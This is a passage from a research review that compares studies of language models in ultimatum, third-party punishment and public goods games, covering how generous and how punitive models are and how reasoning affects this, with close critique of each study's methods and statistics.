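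The generous proposers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment also cited fear of rejection, and many mentioned fairness mainly as a way to make acceptance more likely. In one rationale, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to maximize the chance of getting something. In their revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the seemingly altruistic offers to the risk of rejection.

However, offering far more than half to avoid rejection makes little sense as a calculation. A proposer who raises an offer from $5 to $9 reduces their own share from $5 to $1. Even if the responder is certain to accept $9, the change pays only if the chance of them accepting $5 was below one in five. Neither the human results nor the models' own minimums suggest that equal splits are that risky. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered about 92% of a $10 pie as proposer but set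 a minimum of only about 2% as responder. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a rationale does not show how a model arrived at its offer, and the rationale here may be plausible without being the actual reason for the generous offer.

Other models made the opposite mistake. GPT-5 mini reasoned that a rational responder would accept anything, and it advised people who faced another person to offer only about 3% of the pie. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that human responders refuse less than 25%, so an offer of 25% would leave the proposer with 75% of the pie. They calculated that proposers who followed GPT-5 mini's advice would lose about 92% of that amount on average. The DeepSeek model advised people to offer an AI about 10%, and every one of those offers was below the minimum that it set for itself in the AI's position.

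### Rejecting an offer on someone's behalf

When a model rejects an offer on a person's behalf, that person loses the money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked whether people consider such rejections appropriate. They recruited a representative sample of Americans and analyzed the answers of 1,505. Each participant rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer, from 0 to 10 out of 10. Some rated rejections by a person, and others rated those by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus for choosing the answer that most others in their group had chosen, so the ratings measure what people believe the shared norm to be.

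Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant overall difference between how people judged punishment by a machine and by a person, although they had expected people to accept it less from a machine. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated a model's rejection of the three lowest offers about 0.1 lower than a person's. None of these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven offers. People may therefore object slightly to a machine rejecting very low offers, but the experiment gives no sign of a strong objection.

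People judged models more severely when the models made the offers. In a companion experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated most divisions in the dictator game as less appropriate when a model had chosen them on someone's behalf than when a person had. These included the equal split and every division that left the recipient with less than half. The American participants thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if it came from a model, possibly because the model had given away too much of its user's money. This suggests that many people would disapprove of the offers Llama 3.2 and Mistral made, even though those offers favour the other side.

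These ratings don't show how often a model should reject offers. A person might accept that an assistant can refuse an insulting offer and still want to take the money themselves. The minimum offers that models would accept in Araujo and Uhlig's study also varied so much that the choice of assistant could decide the outcome. An offer of $2 out of $10 would meet GPT-5 mini's typical minimum but fall short of Mistral's.

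### Which explanations fit the results

Calculated self-interest fits GPT-5 mini best. The lowest offer it would accept was close to zero at every stake and against every kind of opponent, and it justified low offers by reasoning backwards from what a self-interested responder would accept. But Araujo and Uhlig used the standard game, so the model may only have retrieved the textbook answer.

Trained accommodation explains these results less well, because it implies that the most generous proposers should also have the lowest minimums. The table shows nearly the reverse. Llama 3.2 and Mistral had the highest offers and the highest minimums, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest of both. The rank correlation between average offer and average minimum is 0.77 across the six models, though six models are too few to establish a general rule.

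An experiment that altered a model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model play the dictator game with prompts that called for either a generous or a selfish player, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two. They then removed the generous or selfish instruction and used this difference to shift the model's activity in other games. In the ultimatum game, shifting it towards generosity raised both the offers the model made and the minimum it would accept, while shifting it towards selfishness lowered both.

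In this model, giving more and demanding more share an internal cause, which fits a norm of fair division better than a habit of giving way. But the direction might only represent "half" as the natural answer to a question about dividing money, with no concern for the other player. Zhang and colleagues found that the push moved dictator gifts towards an equal split, and the features linked to fairness favoured words such as "split" and "equal". The push barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not alter every number, but none of those puzzles involved dividing anything between people.

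If the models had absorbed a norm of fairness, they applied it inconsistently. Llama 3.3 asked for less from human proposers than from programs, although a fairness norm could reasonably lead it to ask for more, since a low offer from a person may seem more insulting. The same model would accept 2% of a small pie but insisted on more than half of a large one, which a fairness norm doesn't explain either.

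Researchers also disagree about how training affects generosity. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback made some models extremely generous. Gu, whose five chatbots all offered between 30% and 47%, suggests that successive rounds of this training have moved models towards human norms and removed such extremes. Both could be right if early training made models too generous and later training corrected this, but the two studies tested different products, so their results cannot settle the question.

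## Paying to punish unfairness, with and without reasoning

A player who rejects an ultimatum offer gives up the money offered. Other experiments set the cost of punishment separately, so punishing the same unfair act may cost little in one round and a lot in the next. In many of them, an observer does the punishing. Models tested in such experiments in 2025 mostly punished readily. In the one study that also tested people, the models punished at least about twice as often as people did. Models trained to reason usually punished less than models that answered immediately, though not in every game.

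### An observer with ten points

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments for *Outraged AI*, with 1,159 people and 4,068 simulated participants. In the main part, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played the game, and each of four models then played it once in the role of each person. The prompt gave the model that person's age, sex, location and scores on questionnaires about traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering, while GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 answered immediately.

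In every round, two players had earned 30 points together and one of them divided the points. The split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. The observer held 10 points and could pay to cut the divider's earnings to zero, which left the other player's share unchanged. The price ranged from 0 to 9 points. Each combination of the six splits and ten prices came up once, making 60 rounds, each with new strangers.

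The table shows how often each group punished over all 60 rounds, then the rates for particular splits and prices. The second set of rates comes from adding up the coefficients Liu and colleagues fitted to the decisions.

| Group | All rounds | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, 9 points | 20:10, free | 20:10, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
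| o3-mini | 68% | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 13% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

DeepSeek-V3 almost always punished unequal splits and left equal ones alone. Fifty of the 60 rounds had an unequal split, so strictly following this rule would give a punishment rate of 83%, and the model's rate was 82%. When punishing was free, moving one point from the recipient to the divider raised its rate from 0 to 99%. The two reasoning models' rates rose almost as sharply. People became harsher more gradually as the split became more unequal.

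Envy does not explain the jump. With 10 points, the observer was 5 points behind the divider after an equal split and only 6 behind after a 16:14 split. Punishment also did not make the two players more equal. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves them with 0 and 14 points, so the gap grows from 2 points to 14. Even punishing a 20:10 split leaves the gap at 10.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models applied a strict rule against unfairness, but their prompt contained part of that rule. According to the prompt, giving exactly 15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and other allocations were "not absolutely fair". A model that took this literally would draw the line between fair and unfair where these models did. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because people drew no such line after receiving instructions that Liu and colleagues describe as identical.

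GPT-3.5 seems to have misunderstood the game. It punished 42% of equal splits when punishing was free and 83% when it cost 4 points. Its overall punishment rate is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it enforced fairness.

Liu and colleagues compare models with people using odds ratios. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing, and the odds ratio is a model's odds divided by a person's. It was 34.8 for GPT-3.5, 11.7 for o3-mini and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. At an average split and price, a person's fitted probability of punishing is about 30%, or odds of 0.42. Multiplying these odds by 44.9 gives odds of 19 for DeepSeek-R1, or a probability of 95%, so the ratio does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 punished 45 times as often as people.

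The December 2025 version of the paper gives inconsistent figures for DeepSeek-V3. It reports an odds ratio of 8.4, but its coefficient of 18.33 implies an odds ratio of about 91 million. The plain punishment rates are a better guide to how harsh DeepSeek-V3 was. Neither of the other numbers is a useful measure, because this kind of statistical model produces enormous, unstable coefficients when a player nearly always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

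The price of punishing hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which punished 92% of 16:14 splits even when this took nine of its ten points. o3-mini's rate for the same split, however, fell from 99% when punishing was free to 35% at the highest price. Liu and colleagues describe the models as less sensitive to cost than people, but for the two reasoning models this depends on the measure. A higher price reduced their odds of punishing slightly more than it reduced people's. The two models still punished often at high prices because their rates started so close to 100%.

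That response to price does not amount to self-interest, since o3-mini still punished 89% of 16:14 splits when it cost a single point.

### Whether emotion drives the punishment

Liu and colleagues argue that models use emotion to guide punishment, as people do. They asked for ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was and how intense it was, first after showing each split and again after the choice. Among unequal splits, more unpleasant ratings went with more punishment. After controlling for the price of punishing, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

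This correlation could arise without the feeling causing the choice. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking for ratings, and all four models punished less. In a group of 76 people, asking for ratings also increased punishment.

The experiment does not isolate emotion as the cause, however. In the version without ratings, Liu and colleagues told the models to output only their choice. In the version with ratings, a model that normally answers at once had to write something about the split first. Writing any extra text, even text unrelated to feelings, might have changed the decision. The researchers ruled this out for people by having another group solve simple arithmetic problems instead of rating emotions, which did not increase punishment, but they did not run this control on the models.

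If the extra text matters, it should have the most effect on models that otherwise write nothing before choosing, and the results roughly fit this. When asked for emotion ratings, o3-mini had about twice the odds of punishing, while GPT-3.5's odds rose by a factor of about 170 in one analysis and about 50 in another. Yet o3-mini's ratings were the most closely related to its choices, and GPT-3.5's were the least. If the request worked by bringing an emotion into the decision, it would more likely have a larger effect on models whose ratings were more closely related to their choices.

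The prompt also contained a sample answer to show the format. In it, the player felt bad about the split (−33 on a scale from −100 to 100), punished the divider, and then felt better (24). Liu and colleagues report that most models felt better after punishing. When o3-mini punished, its average rating rose from −31 to 11, much like the sample. Unlike in the sample, GPT-3.5's ratings fell after it punished. The prompt without ratings also used punishment as its sample answer, so a sample showing punishment cannot alone explain the difference between the two versions. But only the version with ratings linked punishment to feeling bad beforehand and better afterwards.

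The order of events is also a problem. People rated their feelings before they saw the price of punishing, whereas the models received the split, the price and the instruction to choose in one prompt before they were asked for ratings. The models' ratings partly reflected the price. A rise of one standard deviation in price lowered DeepSeek-V3's pleasantness rating by 0.23 standard deviations but changed people's ratings by only 0.01. A reasoning model could also make its choice in its chain of reasoning before it wrote any rating, and the rating might then follow from the choice.

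Liu and colleagues found supporting evidence in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which contained more angry words when the model went on to punish. Earlier punishments also predicted more negative language and more punishment in later rounds, an escalation that people did not show. But an argument for punishing someone will usually contain more negative words than an argument against it, so the word counts cannot show that anger came first.

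The emotion-like state that Liu and colleagues propose therefore remains a hypothesis. They suggest searching for it in the models' internal activity, which would be a more direct test. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt in *Sparks of Rationality* about emotions induced by the prompt. These emotions mostly shifted rejections in the ultimatum game in the same direction as they do in humans, but the shift may come from patterns in the training data.

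### Five models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado tested more directly whether reasoning reduces punishment. They paired reasoning and non-reasoning versions from five model families and had each version play three punishment games 100 times. None of the prompts assigned a persona.

In the ultimatum game, the model stated its minimum acceptable offer out of 100 points. In the second-party game, the model and a partner each began with 100 points and could give the other 50, which the experimenters doubled. In the prompt, the model had given its 50 points and the partner had given nothing, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, the model was an observer while one player took points from another, gaining 30 and costing the victim 50. The model could again pay 6 points to remove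 30 from the taker, which would cancel the taker's gain.

Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Model pair | Minimum acceptable offer | Second-party punishment, out of 100 | Third-party punishment, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 10.0% → 6.8% | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 9.2% → 7.6% | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% → 21.9% | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
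| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 20.1% → 22.1% | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking off and on | 27.5% → 21.2% | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

With reasoning, second-party punishment fell in all five families, from an average of 78 times in 100 to 58. Third-party punishment fell sharply in three families and rose slightly in DeepSeek-V3 and Claude, where it had little room to rise because both already punished at least 95 times in 100. Reasoning had no general effect in the ultimatum game, where the minimum acceptable offer averaged about 15% across the five families without reasoning and 16% with it.

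DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception. The smallest share it accepted was 22% of the pie, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's minimum and close to the 25% that Araujo and Uhlig treat as reasonable for a person. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α was 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning was associated with a stronger aversion to receiving less than the other player.

The abstract of Li and Shirado's paper says that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, which is too broad for these figures.

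The Claude and Qwen rows make the fairest comparison, because each covers one model with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on reduced second-party punishment by 18 in 100 for Claude and 39 in 100 for Qwen, so reasoning seems to have had an effect in that game. But it left Claude's third-party punishment nearly unchanged, while Qwen's fell from 100 to 59.

Some of the decline might come from the order of the options. Li and Shirado always listed punishment as option A and doing nothing as option B, and they listed cooperation as option A in two of their other games. A model biased toward the first option would look both more cooperative and more punitive, and reasoning might simply weaken that bias. The ultimatum game, which had no lettered options, showed no consistent decline. However, GPT-4o chose option A only 13 times in 100 in the second-party game, so it was not simply choosing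 whichever option came first. Li and Shirado acknowledge the possible bias and recommend randomising the order.

Self-interest explains the second-party results less well than it first appears to, because a self-interested model that considered future rounds could have chosen to punish. The prompt said that future interaction was uncertain, and Li and Shirado intended the models to decide as though more rounds might follow. If the partner later gave 50 points, the model would receive 100, so spending 6 points on punishment would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of one such gift by more than 6 percentage points. A self-interested model would save the 6 points if it treated the game as finished.

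Unlike people, the models did not punish more when they were the victims. Zurich students who had been short-changed fined the offender more heavily than outsiders did. In Li and Shirado's experiment, none of the ten versions punished more often as a victim than as an observer, and GPT-4o punished 98 times in 100 as an observer but only 13 as a victim. The offences differed, because the third-party offender took points while the second-party offender only failed to give them. Still, a desire to get even would not produce this pattern. It looks more like enforcement of a rule against taking, perhaps combined with a reluctance to punish on the model's own behalf.

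Models that punished others did not always follow the norm themselves. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, but it punished the taker in every third-party trial.

### Punishment in public and in private

An observer may also punish to earn a reputation for being trustworthy. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) examined this motive in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, using simulated people based on GPT-4o. They asked what such a simulation needs to reproduce published results from human experiments, starting with a 2016 study by Jordan and colleagues.

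The experiment had two stages. In the first, a player with $10 could share it with a second player, but the researchers had programmed the player with the money to keep it all. An observer could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. In the second stage, a newcomer decided how much money to entrust to the observer. The researchers tripled this sum, and the observer chose how much to return. An observer who punished in the first stage might seem more trustworthy to the newcomer and receive more money in the second.

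Without personas, GPT-4o agents wrote out some reasoning before deciding and punished the selfish player every time, even at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Li and Shirado had found that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step greatly reduced its contributions to a public good, but evidently a short written argument does not always stop it from punishing. The prompt here asked the model to assess the situation, which may not lead to the same cost calculation as comparing the payoff of each option.

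Cross and colleagues then gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities. They asked each agent to describe its approach to fairness and to maximizing its own payoff, and to consider what kind of person it was dealing with. With these changes, 64.8% of agents punished when the newcomer would learn of their choice and 48.9% when it would stay private, in a sample of 400.

These agents also reproduced the two main differences found in the human study. Newcomers entrusted 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to observers who had not punished. Punishers returned 55% of what they received, while non-punishers returned 45%.

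Cross and colleagues interpret the 16-point drop as punishment for the sake of reputation, and the punishment that remained in private as a sign of intrinsic motivation. The first interpretation reasonably describes how the agents responded to an audience, but it does not mean that punishment was profitable. If the newcomer also had $10, punishers received about 90 cents more, which became $2.70 after tripling. A punisher who returned 45% of that would keep about $1.50, less than the $2 that punishment cost. The agents could not have known these averages in advance, so some may have punished in the hope of a larger reward.

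The second part of the interpretation is weaker. The same model punished 100% of the time without personas, so the 48.9% figure depends on the characters the researchers wrote and on what those characters said about fairness. The private condition does show that GPT-4o will often have a character pay to punish with no prospect of a reward. Finding out how much of human punishment comes from the same source would require an experiment with people, which Cross and colleagues also recommend.

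### Less than other models, more than people

Liu and colleagues describe models as stricter than people, while Li and Shirado describe reasoning models as less willing to enforce norms. These conclusions can both be correct because Liu and colleagues compared models with people, while Li and Shirado compared models only with one another.

In Liu and colleagues' study, both reasoning models punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but still far more often than people, who punished in 35% of rounds. DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79% of rounds, compared with 82% for DeepSeek-V3. o3-mini punished in 68%, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 is an older and much weaker model, so that gap may have little to do with reasoning.

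The designs also differ in ways that affect how often anyone would punish.

| Feature | Liu and colleagues | Li and Shirado, third-party game | Cross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Keeping 16 to 20 of 30 points | Taking 30 points and costing the victim 50 | Keeping all of $10 |
| Price of punishing | 0 to 9 points | 6 points | $2 |
| Loss to the offender | All 16 to 20 points | 30 points | $6 |
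| Later interaction | None, new strangers each round | Uncertain | A second game with a newcomer |
| Personas | Yes, in the main experiment | No | With and without |
| People in the same experiment | Yes | No | No, compared with published results |

Punishing cost a fixed 6% of the punisher's 100 points in Li and Shirado's study, and up to 90% of the observer's 10 points in Liu and colleagues' study. The first design therefore tested whether a model would punish a serious offence at low cost, while the second also tested how much a model would give up to punish a trivial one. People have more reason to hold back in the second case, so the gap between people and models looks large. When punishment was free and the split was 20:10, people punished 84% of the time and the gap was small.

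The people in Liu and colleagues' experiment also gave up tiny sums. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost about one US cent, yet people still responded to the price. Liu and colleagues suggest that models punish rigidly because they have nothing real at stake, but the lack of real money is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between models and people. A model may instead give more weight to the rule in the prompt and less to a loss the prompt describes as small.

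Models that appear in two of these studies had fairly similar results in both. GPT-4o punished 98 times in 100 in Li and Shirado's third-party game and every time in Cross and colleagues' version without personas. DeepSeek-R1 punished every time in Li and Shirado's game and at least 85% of the time in the unequal splits shown above. The disagreement seems to come more from differences between models than from differences between third-party games, although GPT-4o's leniency as a victim shows that the role can matter a great deal.

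o1 punished at a rate of 59 in 100, similar to the roughly 60% of Zurich observers who fined unfair dictators. Those observers faced a different offence and paid a different price, so the match does not show that o1 behaves like a person. It does show why a fall from 98 to 59 should not by itself count as a loss of normal human punishment. GPT-4o may have been unusually punitive to begin with.

In the models tested so far, reasoning reduces second-party punishment and often reduces third-party punishment, especially when the offence is slight and the price of punishing is high. It has no consistent effect on the minimum acceptable offer. Li and Shirado's phrase "calculated greed" describes the loss of generosity better than it describes these results, because most of the reasoning models still paid to punish more often than not. A trade-off between the severity of the offence and the price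 of punishing explains o3-mini's choices better than self-interest alone.

### Newer models

Most people no longer use the models in these experiments, and the 2026 studies only partly cover newer ones. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in cooperation games without paid punishment. Their choices depended more on strategy than those of non-reasoning models did, and their explanations often included accurate payoff calculations.

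The same study included a harmony game, in which cooperating is the most profitable choice whatever the other player does. The newer models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. Reasoning can therefore prevent mistakes as well as make a model less cooperative. Some of the punishment by older models may have been a mistake of this kind, as GPT-3.5's treatment of equal splits suggests.

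*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers and generations, and included third-party punishment. Overall, it found that models have become more alike in competitive games but not in cooperation, which gives some reason to expect punishment to keep varying between model families. A closer test of the effect of reasoning would run one current model with thinking on and off, raise the price of punishment from zero in small steps, and have people play the same rounds, with the options in random order.

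## Punishing free riders in public goods games

Most of the models that faced a single unfair player were willing to pay to punish that player. A repeated public goods game can test whether such punishment raises contributions, because the same players meet again and can change how much they give. In two studies from 2026, language models played the game with and without a punishment stage. When the models could fine each other, their contributions mostly stayed about the same or fell, and some models fined the generous players most heavily.

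Among people, the option to punish usually raises contributions, but it does not always raise earnings. Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently increased contributions, while its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. If a group of models earned less when it could punish, it would therefore resemble many human groups, but it would be much more unusual for the group to contribute less.

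### One model family in six sizes

Teo borrowed the rules of the game from Herrmann and colleagues. Copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models. The targeting slope is the change in punishment a player received for each extra token contributed, so it is negative if low contributors received the most. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment they gave in the next.

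| Parameters | Final contribution, no fines | Final contribution, with fines | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Received, then given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
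| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Final-round contributions fell slightly at every size. Teo compares this with a rise of about 12 tokens in people, from 3.0 to 15.2.

That comparison makes the models look worse than they were. None of the six could have raised its contributions by 12 tokens, since even the 32B model contributed 8 of its 20 tokens without fines. People's contributions decay when they cannot punish, by 0.91 tokens a round in the Swiss sample Teo used, and fines work mostly by stopping that decay. Qwen's contributions drifted upwards on average at every size, so there was no decay to stop. However, the 14B model could still have contributed over seven tokens more, and its contributions fell. Teo gives no margins of error for the changes, and the two smallest changes may be noise.

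The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. Teo prints the prompts for the contribution decision, and none of them mentions fines. If players received the same prompts when fines were available, they had no information in the first round that a low contribution could be fined. In later rounds, the only evidence of fines would have been the earnings listed in their history. In contrast, people in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment knew about the punishment stage when they decided what to contribute.

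### Whom the models fined

The targeting slope was clearly positive at 1.5B, 7B and 14B, close to zero at 0.5B and 3B, and negative at 32B, so only the largest model directed its fines mainly at low contributors. Teo describes the positive slopes as antisocial punishment and suggests that these models fine the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. The strongly positive first-round slopes at 1.5B and 14B fit this explanation, but the 7B model's first-round slope was negative.

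Teo's measure also differs from the one used in human studies. Herrmann and colleagues count punishment as antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher, whereas Teo's slope doesn't account for the punisher's contribution. Suppose a player who gave 18 tokens fines two others, and the fine is larger for the one who gave 16 than for the one who gave 12. Both fines count as punishment of free riding under Herrmann and colleagues' definition, but together they push Teo's slope upwards. The slope could also be positive if groups that contributed more punished more overall.

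Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment among people, but Teo found almost no link between receiving punishment and giving it among models, and concludes that they were not retaliating. However, the printed prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions and the price of a point, not earlier rounds or fines received. Unless previous prompts remained in its context, a model had no information about earlier punishment and so could not have retaliated.

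The punishment prompt does not explain what the pot is for, so a model would have to recognise the game, or use the rules from an earlier prompt, to see a large contribution as generous. A small model that did neither might answer a list of numbers with numbers of similar size, giving the most punishment points to whoever had contributed the most tokens. Punishment would then rise with contribution, producing a positive slope without any hostility towards generous players. Repeating the rules in the punishment prompt and checking whether the slope changed sign would test for such hostility.

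Teo treats the targeting results as a secondary finding that needs replication, because the slopes changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially with the wording. The program that read the models' answers also recorded zero punishment when it could not find a number in a reply, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher. These false zeros pull slopes towards zero even when they occur at random, although Teo argues that they hardly affect the slopes and correlations. If half of the answers were false zeros, the measured slope would be about half the true one, so the near-zero slopes at 0.5B and 3B could hide some real targeting.

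### Four names for the same fine

Teo checked whether the word "punishment" itself was putting the models off. In separate runs, players could assign "deduction points", "fees", "points" or "punishment points" with identical costs and effects. The results in the first table come from the "deduction" version. Final-round contributions under the four labels were:

| Parameters | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
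|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions were highest with the harshest word at three of the four model sizes, so a dislike of harsh language does not explain the fall. Teo attributes it to the economic cost of the fines. The figures don't really support that conclusion, because a purely economic effect would have been the same under every label, and the label often mattered more than whether fines were available at all. The 14B model contributed 2.2 tokens less with "deductions" than without fines, but 6.6 less with "points". The 7B model contributed slightly more with "fees" than without fines. Either these models respond to wording in some way unrelated to its harshness, or the averages are too noisy to interpret.

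### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Teo also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen in the game without fines, across 360 combinations of model size, sampling temperature, numerical precision, wording and training. Instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round and in the last five rounds, as the trained-accommodation explanation predicts. Whether a model was instruction-tuned affected first-round contributions more than any other factor Teo varied.

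Some of the gap between the two versions may come from their prompts, however. Instruction-tuned models received a request for a decision, while base models received an unfinished sentence about how many tokens a participant places in the pot. Teo's punishment results cover only instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show whether instruction tuning makes a model fine others less or changes whom it fines.

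### Eleven models from several developers

Bin Tareaf ran nearly the same game with open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Eleven models completed enough runs to analyse. Adding the punishment stage significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of the 20-point endowment.

The median model bought punishment in 97% of its runs, though a run counts if any of the four players fined anyone in any of the ten rounds. The amount spent, a median of 2.5 points per player per round, is more informative. At that rate, a group of four would spend 10 points to remove 30, destroying 40 points a round, while full cooperation would gain the group at most 48.

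People sometimes spend even more on punishment. In Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak's *The cost of noise* (2022), players in the standard version of the game spent about a fifth of their endowment on it, compared with an eighth here, and most still contributed at least 8 of their 10 units. Heavy spending on punishment is therefore not always enough to make cooperation collapse.

Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across the eleven models. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the models understand and use the option to punish, but that groups of models respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people.

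Comparing each model with and without fines gives good evidence that adding the fining stage lowered contributions in four models. The correlation is much weaker evidence that the fines themselves caused the drop. Contributions might have fallen first, giving players more free riding to punish. Or some models might have understood the rules poorly, and therefore both spent wastefully and contributed erratically. Seven of the eleven models belong to the Qwen family, so they are hardly eleven independent cases.

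The two models that never punished add little support for the claim that a group does better without punishment. Without fines, Qwen3-8B contributed its whole endowment and Qwen3-14B exactly half, in both the first and last rounds of every run. When everyone contributes the same amount, there is no free rider to fine, so even a model that strictly enforced fairness would have saved its points. Models this rigid might also have kept contributing the same amount after a fine.

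A stronger test would keep the prompt the same and have the program impose fines of random size on random players. Bin Tareaf's main results show how much the models spent but not whom they fined, so it is hard to tell whether a fall in contributions is a strange or sensible reaction.

### Why badly aimed fines fail

A fine encourages contributions only if contributing more reduces it. Without fines, a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed. Let b be the number of extra punishment points a player receives for contributing one more token. Each point takes three tokens away, so the effect of that contribution on the player's payoff is

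change in payoff = −0.6 − 3b

This is positive only if b is below −0.2, meaning that each additional token contributed must reduce the player's loss from punishment by more than 0.2 points. Over the 20-token endowment, punishment must take over four points more from a free rider than from someone who contributes everything.

Punishment encourages contributing only to the extent that free riders are fined more than contributors. If players fine everyone equally, or at random, b is zero and a player still loses 0.6 on each token contributed, as they would without punishment, while the fines leave the players poorer. If a full contributor already receives three punishment points, a free rider must receive seven before free riding stops being profitable.

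When b is positive, the fines reward free riding. Teo does not give the unit of the targeting slope, but if it counts points, the 1.5B model's slope of 0.62 means that a player lost about 2.5 tokens for each additional token contributed, four times the usual loss. A player who understood this would contribute nothing. On the same assumption, the 32B model's slope of −0.25 would give a player a net gain of only 0.15 tokens for each token contributed, and that model's contributions did not rise either.

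For that model, poorly targeted fines cannot be the whole problem, because players also have to notice the incentive and respond to it. When Teo asked the 32B model what it would contribute if the others gave a stated amount, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave, much like those of people who cooperate if others do. So it can adjust to a number in the prompt. Perhaps it did not adjust to fines because the prompts did not mention them, or because, as Teo argues, it settles on a response to this type of game and keeps to it.

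Badly aimed punishment also works less well in human experiments. In the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied, low contributors usually gave more after being fined, but the increase per punishment point was smaller where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.87). Contributing more is a poor way to avoid punishment if generous players get fined too.

Uncertainty about fines can do similar damage. Salahshour and colleagues divided 320 people among four versions of the game. In the control version, each unit spent on punishment removed three units. In the noisiest version, it removed a random amount between zero and six. The average fine per unit spent was the same, so the formula would predict the same incentive if both groups aimed their fines in the same way. But the noisiest group spent about twice as much on antisocial punishment as the control group, contributed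 less and earned 45% less. Language models that choose their targets erratically could expose each other to similar uncertainty, although nobody has shown that models react to it as people do.

### Agents with instructions to punish

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), at the University of Otago and two other universities, told agents whom to punish, so the agents did not have to choose a target. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate together in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating, and ordering the expensive one counted as defecting because the others paid for part of it.

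The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies. Easy-going cooperators always ordered the budget meal and never punished. Cooperator-punishers also ordered the budget meal, and punished anyone who did not. Moralists did the same, but also punished those who had failed to punish. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them, and then always ordered the budget meal.

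After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and might copy that agent's strategy. A formula set the chance of copying:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

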